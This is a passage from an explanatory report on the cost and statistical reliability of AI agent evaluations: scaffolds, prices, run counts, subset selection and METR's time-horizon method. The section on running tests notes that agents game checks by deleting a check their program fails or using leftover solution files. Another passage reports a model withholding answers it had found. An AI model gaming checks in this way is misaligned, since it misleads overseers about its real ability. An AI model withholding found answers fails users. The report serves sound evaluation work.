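| GPT-6 Astra | Intelligence Index, September 2026 | $3.26 | TRT Haber |
| Claude Opus 5 | AA-Briefcase | $17.79 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Users' own tasks | $6.17 | Arena |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Users' own tasks | $0.75 | Arena |
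| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Users' own tasks | $0.19 | Arena |

The rows are comparable only within the same test. In the September index, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53, but Fable 5.1 cost more than twice as much.

### Why the scaffold changes the price

Because the model rereads its record at every step, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the input. The software-repair agent would need about four million input tokens for 100 steps, compared with one million for 50. Caching makes the rereading cheaper but does not change this growth.

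The scaffold sets how many steps the agent may take and how much text each one adds to the record. A scaffold that pastes a whole web page into the record costs more than one that keeps only the relevant part. Some scaffolds also make extra model calls to plan or check the work. Small design choices can prevent cache reuse too. If a scaffold rewrites the start of the record at every step, the text after the change no longer matches the cache, and the evaluator pays full price for all of it.

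*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that costs on identical tasks differed 33-fold in Exgentic, a $22,000 sweep across agent configurations, and treats the choice of scaffold as a main cause. Agent configurations can also differ in the model, so comparisons that hold the model fixed are more informative about the scaffold's effect. The first four rows below come from Kapoor and colleagues. The last two come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and the project's site.

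| Model and benchmark | Scaffold | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Online Mind2Web | SeeAct | 42.3% | $171 |
| GPT-5, Online Mind2Web | Browser-Use | 32.0% | $736 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Online Mind2Web | SeeAct | 36.7% | $246 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Online Mind2Web | Browser-Use | 40.0% | $1,577 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench Hard | CORE-Agent | 42.2% | $169 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Code | 77.8% | $87 |

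With the model fixed, costs differ two- to sixfold, far less than 33-fold but still more than many differences between models. A scaffold that suits one model can also be wrong for another. Browser-Use raised Claude Sonnet 4's score slightly but cut GPT-5's by ten points, and it cost more with both. A fair comparison may therefore require paying to run each model with several scaffolds. A single general-purpose scaffold would avoid that expense. HAL's was cheaper than the specialised ones in 20 of 24 comparisons, but it usually scored lower.

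### Why spending more often doesn't raise the score

A cheaper run matched or beat the most expensive one on eight of HAL's nine benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues also compared models with more and less reasoning, the text a model writes to itself before it answers. More reasoning gave the same score or a lower one in 21 of 36 comparisons. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* found no significant link between token cost and score, but its nine combinations of model and scaffold were too few to rule out a moderate link.

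Spending more may not produce better results. A higher price per token buys a model that is better on average, but it may not be better at a particular task. Agents also often fail for reasons that extra thinking cannot fix, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. A stuck agent may keep trying until it reaches its limit, so failures can cost more than successes.

The instructions can matter as well. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, tells agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes followed this instruction so strictly that it gave no answer even when it had found the right information. With extra reasoning, it scored 13.8% for $780, while OpenAI's o3 scored 38.8% for $15.

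Differences in method may explain why these results seem to conflict with AISI's finding that larger token budgets raise scores on mathematics and hacking tasks. AISI gave the same agent a larger budget and counted any success along the way, so the score could not fall. HAL's comparisons across models mix differences in price, ability and scaffold. Its reasoning budgets were also small. For Anthropic's models, "high" meant 4,096 tokens, while AISI's budgets ran to millions. HAL also ran most configurations only once, so some of the 21 cases may be due to chance.

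Current models perform better at higher effort settings, but with diminishing returns. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 used 11 times as many output tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, and its index score rose from 58 to 66. Moving from the second-highest setting to the highest raised the score from 65 to 66 and the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76. A company choosing a model for office work would probably not pay for that last point, but an evaluator who needs to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack has better reason to.

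### Why prices fall and bills rise

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of running models on three benchmarks (science questions, competition mathematics and software repair) by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price on the market. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, it found that the cost of running a model with a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year, while the cost of running the best-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. The overall cost of benchmarking, across all the models in the data, stayed level or increased.

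Both can be true because the best models do much more computation per question. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times more inference, so the bill for the best score rises tenfold. Someone who needs a fixed level of performance pays less each year, but an evaluator of new models always has to pay for the latest level. The evidence is strongest for the science questions, where the data cover 93 models. For software repair the data cover only 19, and the margin of error includes no fall in price.

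Autumn 2026 offers an example of a falling price. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, and by mid-November the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched its index score at about 15% of the cost per task. The cost of testing a leading model has not risen steadily, but it was several times higher in June 2026 than in 2025:

- Early in 2025, running seven benchmarks cost Artificial Analysis $109 for GPT-4o and $2,767 for o1, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*.
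- Late in 2025, the full index cost $1,498 for Claude Opus 4.5, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*.
- In June 2026, it cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*.

The June figure may be too high, since Artificial Analysis only started to include cached tokens in its cost reports that month. The tests also changed between these dates, which partly explains the difference. When models get nearly everything right on a set of short questions, evaluators replace it with longer and harder tasks. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped the science questions from its index and soon afterwards added command-line tasks and office automation. The cost per task for Claude Fable 5.1 went from $3.76 to $7.63 within about a week, although Anthropic had not changed the model. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* now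 gives $10.85. The total bill probably rose less than the cost per task, because the model's output for the whole index fell from about 144 million tokens to 110 million.

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) gives a much wider range for the fall in prices, from 9-fold to 900-fold per year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower estimates partly to counting the extra tokens that reasoning models use, and partly to later data on many more models. Cottier's main point doesn't depend on the exact rate. Many people can soon afford to use a model's new abilities, so evaluators who wait for the price to drop will learn about those abilities when they are already in wide use. Cottier estimates that thorough, timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year. Waiting still makes sense for many academic questions that can be studied with last year's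 model, such as whether a scoring method works.

### Costs other than compute

Evaluators often compare models with people, which requires people to do the same tasks. For RE-Bench, METR collected 71 attempts by human experts, each lasting up to eight hours, for a total of up to 568 hours. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, this human baseline would cost up to about $57,000, while the GPUs for one pass by an agent cost at most $840. But METR can reuse the baseline for every later model.

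Expert grading is a recurring cost. CORE-Bench Hard asks agents to reproduce the results of 45 scientific papers, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% under automatic grading. After the HAL team checked the answers by hand, the score rose to 95.5%, a difference of about eight papers, and the team declared the benchmark solved. The leaderboard lists only API costs, so the $87 shown for that run excludes the hours spent correcting the score.

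Getting an evaluation to run properly also takes work. Kapoor and colleagues say that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before their shared harness cut the time to hours. They built software from scratch to manage hundreds of virtual machines. They also lost about $1,000 on a customer-service benchmark when they discovered that its official scaffold contained examples from the test.

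*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes similar work on inspect_evals, a public, AISI-supported collection of more than 70 evaluations. Groups of five to ten volunteer engineers work for five weeks under a project manager. People have to repeat the manual tests whenever an evaluation's code changes.

Test material can be the most expensive item. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, chief executive of the evaluation company EquiStamp, said his company had been asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Canal said he would need to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where one costs $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up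 prices.

At those prices, 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and HAL's entire $40,000 would not buy one. A flaw also stops being useful for this purpose once it becomes public. The estimate comes from one tester. One AI company dismissed the problem and told Canal that the company's model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That might save money, but the evaluator would lose control over what the test contains, and the model would be attacking other people's software.

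More ordinary tests also need new material, because developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not. TRT Haber reports that Artificial Analysis raised the share of secret tests in its index from 20% to 45% over three versions. Secret tasks are harder to share, so several organisations may each pay to write their own.

### Who is priced out?

The clearest evidence of high cost is what evaluators leave out. HAL has money from several foundations and free API credits from OpenAI and Google, but its team skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. They used 50 of the 500 tasks in a well-known software benchmark and mostly ran each configuration once. Running everything eight times would have raised the total cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that HAL's data later grew to 29,923 runs and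 54 models. Only nine of those models appear on every benchmark, and the paper attributes many of the missing model-benchmark combinations to cost.

Volunteers who contribute to inspect_evals often check that a new evaluation gives the right results by testing only a random subset, spending at most $100 or using 10% to 20% of the data. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this adds noise and can miss rare but important cases. By comparison, even OpenAI's cheaper version of PaperBench costs about $4,200 per evaluation.

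Universities appear to be falling behind companies in evaluating AI models. Gundlach and colleagues argue that benchmarking has become too expensive for independent and academic researchers, and that this has encouraged private firms like Artificial Analysis, which can afford to test many models but keep some of their data private. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* similarly reports that startups and academic labs struggle to reproduce developers' published results.

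None of these sources counts the groups that wanted to run a test and gave up, so the size of the problem is unknown. Testers also told Axios about two obstacles besides money, shared accounts with strict usage caps and having only days to work before a release. At the median cost of Arena users' tasks, $100 pays for about 520 tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 130 with GPT-6.1 Sol or 16 with Claude Opus 5.5. A student can do useful work with cheap models, but 16 tasks are too few to compare the most expensive ones.

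## How many runs does a reliable result need?

The number of runs depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. A few hundred can show that one agent is far better than another. Showing that one is only slightly better takes thousands, and showing that a model almost never does something dangerous can take hundreds of thousands. Evaluators who cannot pay for that many have to make a weaker claim or choose their tasks more cleverly.

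### Where the error comes from

Suppose the software-repair agent attempts 100 faulty programs once each and repairs 50. Its true success rate could be higher or lower than 50% for two reasons. The evaluator may have collected unusually easy or hard programs, and the agent may have been lucky or unlucky on the ones she collected. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide by a researcher at Anthropic, separates these sources of error. With *n* tasks and *k* runs on each,

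variance of the average score = (B + W/k) / n

B is the variance between tasks, which is large when the agent can easily repair some programs and cannot repair others. W is the variance from one run to the next within a task, averaged over all tasks. If the agent has a chance *p* of repairing a program, the variance within that task is p(1 − p). This is zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* is 0.5. The square root of the total variance is the standard error, and the measured score lies within two standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time.

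The table assumes B = 0.15 and W = 0.10, which add up to 0.25, as they must for an agent that succeeds half the time. The third column treats the tasks as a sample of all similar tasks. The last column covers only the agent's score on these particular tasks, so it leaves out B.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error for tasks of this kind | Standard error for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
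| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 100 | 5.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 100 tasks, 8 runs each | 800 | 4.0 points | 1.1 points |
| 800 tasks, 1 run each | 800 | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |

Running each task eight times costs eight times as much as running it once, but reduces the error for tasks of this kind only from 5.0 points to 4.0, because repeats do not reduce B. Spending the same money on 700 new tasks would reduce it to 1.8. Someone who only wants to know whether a leaderboard would show the same score again can use the last column, where repeats work as well as new tasks. Someone making a claim about software repair in general needs the third column.

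The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so misreading one passage may cause a model to get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Software benchmarks that take many tasks from the same project may have a similar problem.

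Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run variation directly. They tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults from open-source projects, using two scaffolds and two randomness settings for each model. They repeated every combination ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. Across these identical repeats, the best and worst scores of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, which on 500 tasks implies a W of about 0.11, close to the value in the table.

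Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, but setting it to zero does not remove this variation. Chips still round numbers slightly differently from run to run, which can change a token and then everything after it. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, a model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then worded its plan slightly differently. It searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other, and only the directory search led to a successful repair. Temperature zero also changes what the test measures. With the same scaffold, one model averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

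### Comparing two models

Many readers of a benchmark want to know which of two models is better. An evaluator usually accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist, and wants an 80% chance of detecting one that does. This chance is called the power of the test. The number of tasks she needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

where *d* is the difference she wants to detect and V is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on a task. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. If both models score near 50% and each gets its own set of tasks, V is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. To detect a difference of five points, she needs 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 tasks for each model. Detecting half that difference takes four times as many.

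She needs far fewer tasks if she gives both models the same ones. A task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out when she subtracts one score from the other. Wang (2025) examined more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, a study from Meta, and found that when both models attempt the same tasks, V is usually about p(1 − p), or 0.25 for models near 50%. She then needs about 785 tasks, all of which both models attempt.

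Wang also found that most of the remaining variance usually comes from the runs, since much of the variance between tasks cancels out. Repeats are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating one model's score. The next table shows how many tasks are needed to detect a five-point difference if 0.05 of the 0.25 variance comes from differences between tasks and 0.20 from the runs.

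| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 785 | 785 |
| 2 | 471 | 942 |
| 4 | 314 | 1,256 |
| 8 | 236 | 1,888 |

A run on a new task still gives more information than a repeat run. But with eight runs per task instead of one, the evaluator needs 70% fewer tasks and 2.4 times as many runs in total. That is worthwhile for a hacking test in which each unpublished flaw costs $50,000 or more, but not if she already has plenty of tasks and the model is expensive. How much of the variation in scores comes from tasks rather than runs also differs between tests. On a code-reasoning test at low temperature, Wang found that most of it came from differences between tasks. All the data came from tests scored by correctness.

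If an evaluator cares only about one fixed benchmark, run-to-run variation is the only source of uncertainty. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that on SWE-bench Verified, detecting a two-point difference takes about nine full runs of the benchmark per agent, and a one-point difference takes 36. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) reports that one full run with GPT-5.2 Codex costs $225. At that price, comparing two agents would cost about $4,000 to detect a two-point difference and $16,000 to detect a one-point difference.

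Some benchmarks now require repeated runs. *DeltaSelect* (2026) reports that TerminalBench's current leaderboard asks for at least five runs per task. An earlier version had 89 tasks, and with W = 0.10, five runs on each would reliably detect only differences of about six points or more, even if the conclusions applied only to those tasks. Many published rankings make finer distinctions than their data can support. In one public comparison of models, *evalci* (2026) found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

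Smaller tests can still be useful if evaluators report the uncertainty. In *Our Experience Running Independent Evaluations on LLMs*, a small team wrote 105 university-level maths problems in Spanish and spent about $290 on computing, mostly API credits. Rankings from single runs were unstable. Averaging two runs removed most of the instability, and adding a third mainly narrowed the error bars. The team recommends a small pilot to measure the variation before choosing how many runs to do, since other tasks and models may behave differently.

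### Measuring consistency

An average does not show whether an agent is dependable, so the earlier comparison of models A and B also counted the programs that each model repaired in all ten attempts. Researchers write this metric as pass^k, meaning success in all *k* runs. The related metric pass@k measures how often at least one of *k* runs succeeds.

The evaluator can estimate both pass@k and pass^k from the same data. Suppose the agent repaired a program in seven of ten runs. She can choose three of those ten runs in 120 ways, and 35 of these contain only successes, so the estimated chance that three runs all succeed (pass^3) is 35/120, or 29%. All but one of the 120 choices contain at least one success, so the estimated chance of succeeding at least once (pass@3) is 99%. She then averages each figure over all the tasks. An attacker who can keep trying has a success rate closer to pass@k,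 while a customer with one refund to claim would care more about pass^k.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service. An agent talks to a simulated customer who wants, for example, to return part of an order, and the harness checks whether the shop's database ends up in the right state. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task on all eight runs, was only about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, that chance would have been about 2%. GPT-4o was therefore probably dependable on some tasks and inconsistent or almost always unsuccessful on the rest.

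Current models still succeed inconsistently when they repeat a task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times per model. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single runs, but its pass^20, the share of tasks it completed in all 20 runs, was 47.5%. Kimi K3 fell from 57.4% to 17.6%, so the gap between the two models grew from nine points to 30. Pass^20 is a demanding standard, since an agent with a 95% chance of completing a task will succeed 20 times in a row only 36% of the time. But the failures may be hard to spot in use, because many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the company's records.

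*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately from success. For each task, it calculates (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs, then averages over tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in five of five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score needs to be reported with the success rate.

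This metric is related to W, because (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p). An agent with W = 0.10 therefore has a consistency of 0.6. With only five runs per task, the formula underestimates W by a fifth on average, so this agent's consistency would appear to be about 0.68. Evaluators should therefore not compare consistency scores based on different numbers of runs.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA and a corrected part of τ-bench. Accuracy rose considerably over this period, but consistency remained low, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The twelve metrics also cover how an agent responds to reworded instructions, broken tools and changed data formats, and how well it predicts its own failures. The protocol requires five identical runs and five reworded versions of each task, plus runs with deliberate faults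 and altered formats, so a complete profile takes more than ten runs per task.

### What repeats would cost HAL

To estimate how often an agent succeeds in all eight of eight runs, an evaluator needs at least eight runs. That would cost HAL about $320,000, eight times what it spent. The cost of one agent's attempt at PaperBench would rise from $9,700 to about $78,000.

The extra $280,000 would have little effect on some of HAL's results. HAL's software benchmark has 50 tasks. With the same B and W as before, eight runs per task would reduce the standard error of an estimate of performance on software repair in general only from 7.1 points to 5.7. The standard error for those 50 tasks alone would fall from 4.5 points to 1.6, and HAL could report consistency, which it cannot measure with one run per task.

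Repeats are wasted on tasks with the same outcome every time. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical sweeps with the model GLM-5.1 over 32 test points. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. An evaluator who knew this in advance could run the 16 stable points once each instead of five times, cutting the total number of runs by 40%. She would need a pilot to find them, and probably a new one for each model. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used 52 runs on a single task for each pairing of agent and model. This shows in detail how an agent's results vary on that task, but gives almost no information about other tasks.

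### Getting the same answer from fewer tasks

The formulas above assume that the evaluator knows nothing about her tasks before she starts. If earlier models have already attempted them, she can use their results to choose a smaller set. One method comes from item response theory, which psychologists and test designers use for exams. A common version gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

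p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. With a = 1, a model three units above it has a 95% chance. The information that an answer gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), so a question at 50% is worth more than five questions at 95%.

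The evaluator first estimates *a* and *b* for every question from the earlier models' answers. She then gives a new model a few of the questions, estimates its ability θ from the results, and uses the formula to predict its score on all of them. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, a project called tinyBenchmarks used item response theory to cut MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. With 100 random questions, the standard error could be as high as five points. The method does better because it uses earlier results to estimate how hard the other 13,900 questions are.

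Flash-HELM uses a different approach, which the same article describes as coarse-to-fine. The evaluator tests all the models with little compute, then uses more on only the best. For example, if 30 models each answer 1% of the questions and the best five then answer the full set, the work equals about 5.3 full evaluations instead of 30. The ranking is precise at the top and rough further down. The analysis of HELM behind this method found the savings of 100 to 200 times mentioned earlier.

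It is harder to save compute on agent benchmarks because they have dozens or hundreds of tasks instead of thousands, each result is noisier, and the score depends on the scaffold as well as the model. Wang doubts that item response theory works well under these conditions, because evaluators cannot tell from a few noisy runs whether a question is hard or a model failed by chance.

In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tried a simpler rule on TerminalBench and seven benchmarks from HAL, keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. Tasks that nearly every agent solves or fails do little to distinguish agents. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven of the eight benchmarks, which makes testing about two to three times cheaper, close to the 2 to 3.5 times mentioned earlier. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.94 with those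 from the full benchmarks, where 1 means the same order. Random selections of the same size did worse on average, and the lowest correlation was about 0.54.

The rule needs data from five to ten agents on the full benchmark to work, and from closer to fifteen to give stable results. It failed on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, because only four of its 65 tasks were in the middle range.

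Choosing tasks that about half of agents solve also distorts the score. Asgari and colleagues adapted this method to select 20% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, then compared each agent's score on those tasks with its score on all 500. The typical error was 12.6 points, compared with 3.3 for a random selection. Most agents solve well over half of the full benchmark, so their scores on the selected tasks are too low.

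The best method for choosing a subset of SWE-bench Verified tasks had a typical error of 1.8 points and needed no earlier results. It sorts tasks into categories by features such as the software project and the length of the description, then takes one task from each category in turn. For GPT-5.2 Codex, it reduced the cost from $225 to $47 with an error of 0.8 points. On a set of programming contest problems, however, its typical error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection. Random selection is a safe default for estimating a score, but a single random selection is riskier for ranking agents.

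The right choice of tasks also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Asgari and colleagues had a separate model rate the difficulty of each task and chose the hardest. On SWE-bench Verified, 53% of these tasks revealed a failure, nearly twice the rate for random selection. This method suits a developer looking for faults to fix, but it would give a misleading score.

| Kind of test | Method | Saving | What it preserves |
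|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Fewer questions, with full tests only for the best models | 100 to 200 times | Nearly the same ranking |
| Agent tasks | Tasks of middle difficulty | 2 to 3.5 times | The ranking, but not the scores |
| Agent tasks | A fifth of the tasks, spread over categories | About 5 times | The score, on some benchmarks |
| Tasks that train a model | No general method | Almost none | – |

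Tests where the task is to train a model are hard to shrink, but in rare cases researchers can do all the training in advance. Training the designs in NAS-Bench-101, a benchmark for methods that search for good neural network designs, took more than 100 years of computing time on Google's AI chips. Other researchers can now look up the results. This works only if researchers can list every possible design beforehand, which they can't do when an agent writes its own training code.

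### What a smaller test misses

Ndzomga argues that benchmark scores are misleading anyway and that their flaws affect rankings less, which is a reasonable defence of leaderboards. More runs cannot fix every flaw. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 tasks because of errors.

Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities often need to know whether a model can do a particular thing, not just how it ranks. The evidence may lie in the hardest tasks, which a middle-difficulty filter discards because almost no earlier agent has solved them. Ndzomga recommends a full run after a large jump in ability, but an evaluator who has run only the smaller set may not notice the jump. A smaller set can also leave too few tasks to assess a single skill. If a benchmark has ten cryptography tasks and the evaluator keeps a fifth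 of them, she has two.

The clearest drawback of a smaller evaluation is that it can miss rare failures. If a model fails on only one of 500 tasks, a random sample of 100 tasks has an 80% chance of leaving that task out. If it fails at random in one run out of 1,000, an evaluator has an 86% chance of seeing the failure at least once in 2,000 runs, but only a 33% chance in 400.

Even a full benchmark is far too small to measure the rarest failures. An evaluator who sees no failures in *N* runs can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*, so a hundred runs without a failure are compatible with a rate of almost 3%. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 runs would take about 300,000 runs without one, which would cost about $550,000 at HAL's average of $1.84 per run. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain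 sampling computationally infeasible for probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Such rare failures still matter because a widely used model handles billions of requests.

Some researchers try to estimate these rates without waiting for the failures to happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful response, such as help with making a dangerous chemical. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so the researchers can extend the trend to up to 1,000 times more queries than they tested. The forecast depends on the trend continuing and on the test queries resembling real ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the rate of another rare behaviour, extreme use of computing resources, in 12 models.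 The estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts, so a failure rate means little unless the evaluator also states which prompts it covers.

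## How does a test become a shared metric or standard?

A test becomes a shared metric when people who did not design it can run it, get about the same number and agree on what the number means. It becomes a standard when they also agree on a written specification. Most of the effort comes before the final run, and published scores rarely reflect the compute used in that earlier work.

| Step | What evaluators do | Compute |
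|---|---|---|
| Define the metric | Decide what the number should measure | None |
| Build tasks | Write tasks and checks, and time people on them | Sandboxes |
| Run pilots | Try a few tasks, then tune prompts and settings | Inference, often more than for the final result |
| Find broken tasks | Run a do-nothing agent and read records of runs | Sandboxes and some inference |
| Validate the judge | Have people grade a sample of the same answers | Inference for the judge |
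| Compare harnesses | Run the same models and tasks in two harnesses | Twice the runs |
| Reproduce the result | Have another team repeat the test | A second full sweep |
| Write the specification | Record the tasks, settings and scoring rules | None |
| Rerun on new models | Repeat the test after each important release | One sweep per model |

Much of this sequence follows *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya.

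An evaluator starts by deciding what the metric should measure. To test whether an agent can repair software, for example, the evaluator has to choose between short programs and large projects that many people have worked on, because results on 200 short programs don't support claims about large ones. The network also considers it best practice to preregister, which means writing down the planned experiments and drafting the report before starting to work with the model. This makes it harder to pick out the most striking result afterwards.

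Evaluators then try the test on a small scale and adjust the prompts and settings until the results reflect the model's abilities. They should use separate tasks for this, because otherwise they will tune the settings to the tasks that produce the final score. The network suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70% to 80% of tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation.

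The evaluator with 200 faulty programs might therefore use 5 for first experiments, 150 for tuning and 45 for the final evaluation. Trying ten settings once on every tuning program takes 1,500 runs, while running the final evaluation ten times on each of its 45 programs takes 450. At about $1.50 a run with caching, tuning costs $2,250 and the final evaluation costs $675. With only 45 programs in the final evaluation, and the same B and W as before, the standard error for software repair in general is about six points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and someone with thousands of tasks can tune on a much smaller share.

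A pilot can also reveal a problem with the copy of the model being tested. An evaluator who hosts an open-weight model may compress its parameters too far or format the prompts incorrectly, and a cloud company may serve a weaker version than the developer does. The network advises comparing early results with published scores and investigating any large gap.

### What only running the test reveals

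Some faults appear only when an agent attempts the tasks. In τ-bench, the correct response is sometimes to refuse the customer's request, and an agent that does nothing passes those tasks because it leaves the database in the right state. This helps explain why a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the original airline tasks. Running such an agent uses hardly any tokens, so it is one of the cheapest checks.

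Agents also take shortcuts that task writers did not expect. They may search for answers online, delete a check that their program fails, or find a solution file left in the sandbox. Evaluators catch these shortcuts by reading the records of runs. With thousands of runs, they need another model to flag the suspicious ones, and people then have to check a sample of its flags.

Automated judges need similar checks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* describes a 2025 joint testing exercise by government institutes in which automated judges disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases. Guessing pass or fail at random would produce disagreement about half the time, so the upper end of that range is poor.

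The disagreement rate alone does not show how wrong the final score is. If a judge passes as many bad answers as it fails good ones, the average is still right, although many individual grades are wrong. If the judge is mostly too generous, the evaluator can correct the average. Suppose a judge passes 60% of 1,000 answers. People grade a random 100 of them and pass 52, while the judge passes 62 of the same 100. The judge is about ten points too generous, so a better estimate is 50%. Statisticians call a more refined version of this method prediction-powered inference, and the network suggests it for automated judges. The estimate of the judge's bias has its own sampling error, so a small sample of human grades can correct a large bias but not a small one.

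The harness can change the score too. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a common format for evaluation results, reports that different evaluation software gives different scores for nominally identical evaluations. When METR (2026) moved its time-horizon tests from its own harness, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect, it compared five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, apparently because its scaffold and prompts suited them slightly better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Inspect, 164 minutes against 122, but the difference was within the margins of error. At six runs per task, comparing five models on METR's original 170 tasks takes 5,100 runs in each harness.

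Such a difference does not necessarily mean one harness is faulty. The network recommends that evaluators always score outputs the same way, but it allows prompts and settings to vary between models when the goal is to find out what each model can do. A prompt that works badly with one model reveals little about that model's ability.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon has been through all these steps in public, including several corrections. It rests on a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, for which METR has an estimate of how long each takes a person. An agent attempts every task several times. METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time:

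p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The success rate follows a logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of *t*, the same S-shaped curve used in item response theory. The logarithm of *t* serves as the task's difficulty and the logarithm of *h* as the agent's ability. METR gets the difficulty from people's working time, while item response theory estimates it from the models' answers.

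When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%. An agent with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 1 has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is one hour. With a slope of 0.5, its 50% horizon would still be four hours, but its 80% horizon would be only 15 minutes. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in reliability.

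METR chooses *h* and β to make the observed successes and failures as likely as possible. The tasks come from about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four families of one task each. To calculate the margin of error, METR redraws the families, tasks and runs at random many times, repeats the fit each time and measures how much the horizon changes.

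The human times in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come from contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average, who generally attempt the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For times of two and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. METR compares the contractors to new hires or freelancers because they don't know the project beforehand. Someone who already works on similar code every day would probably be faster.

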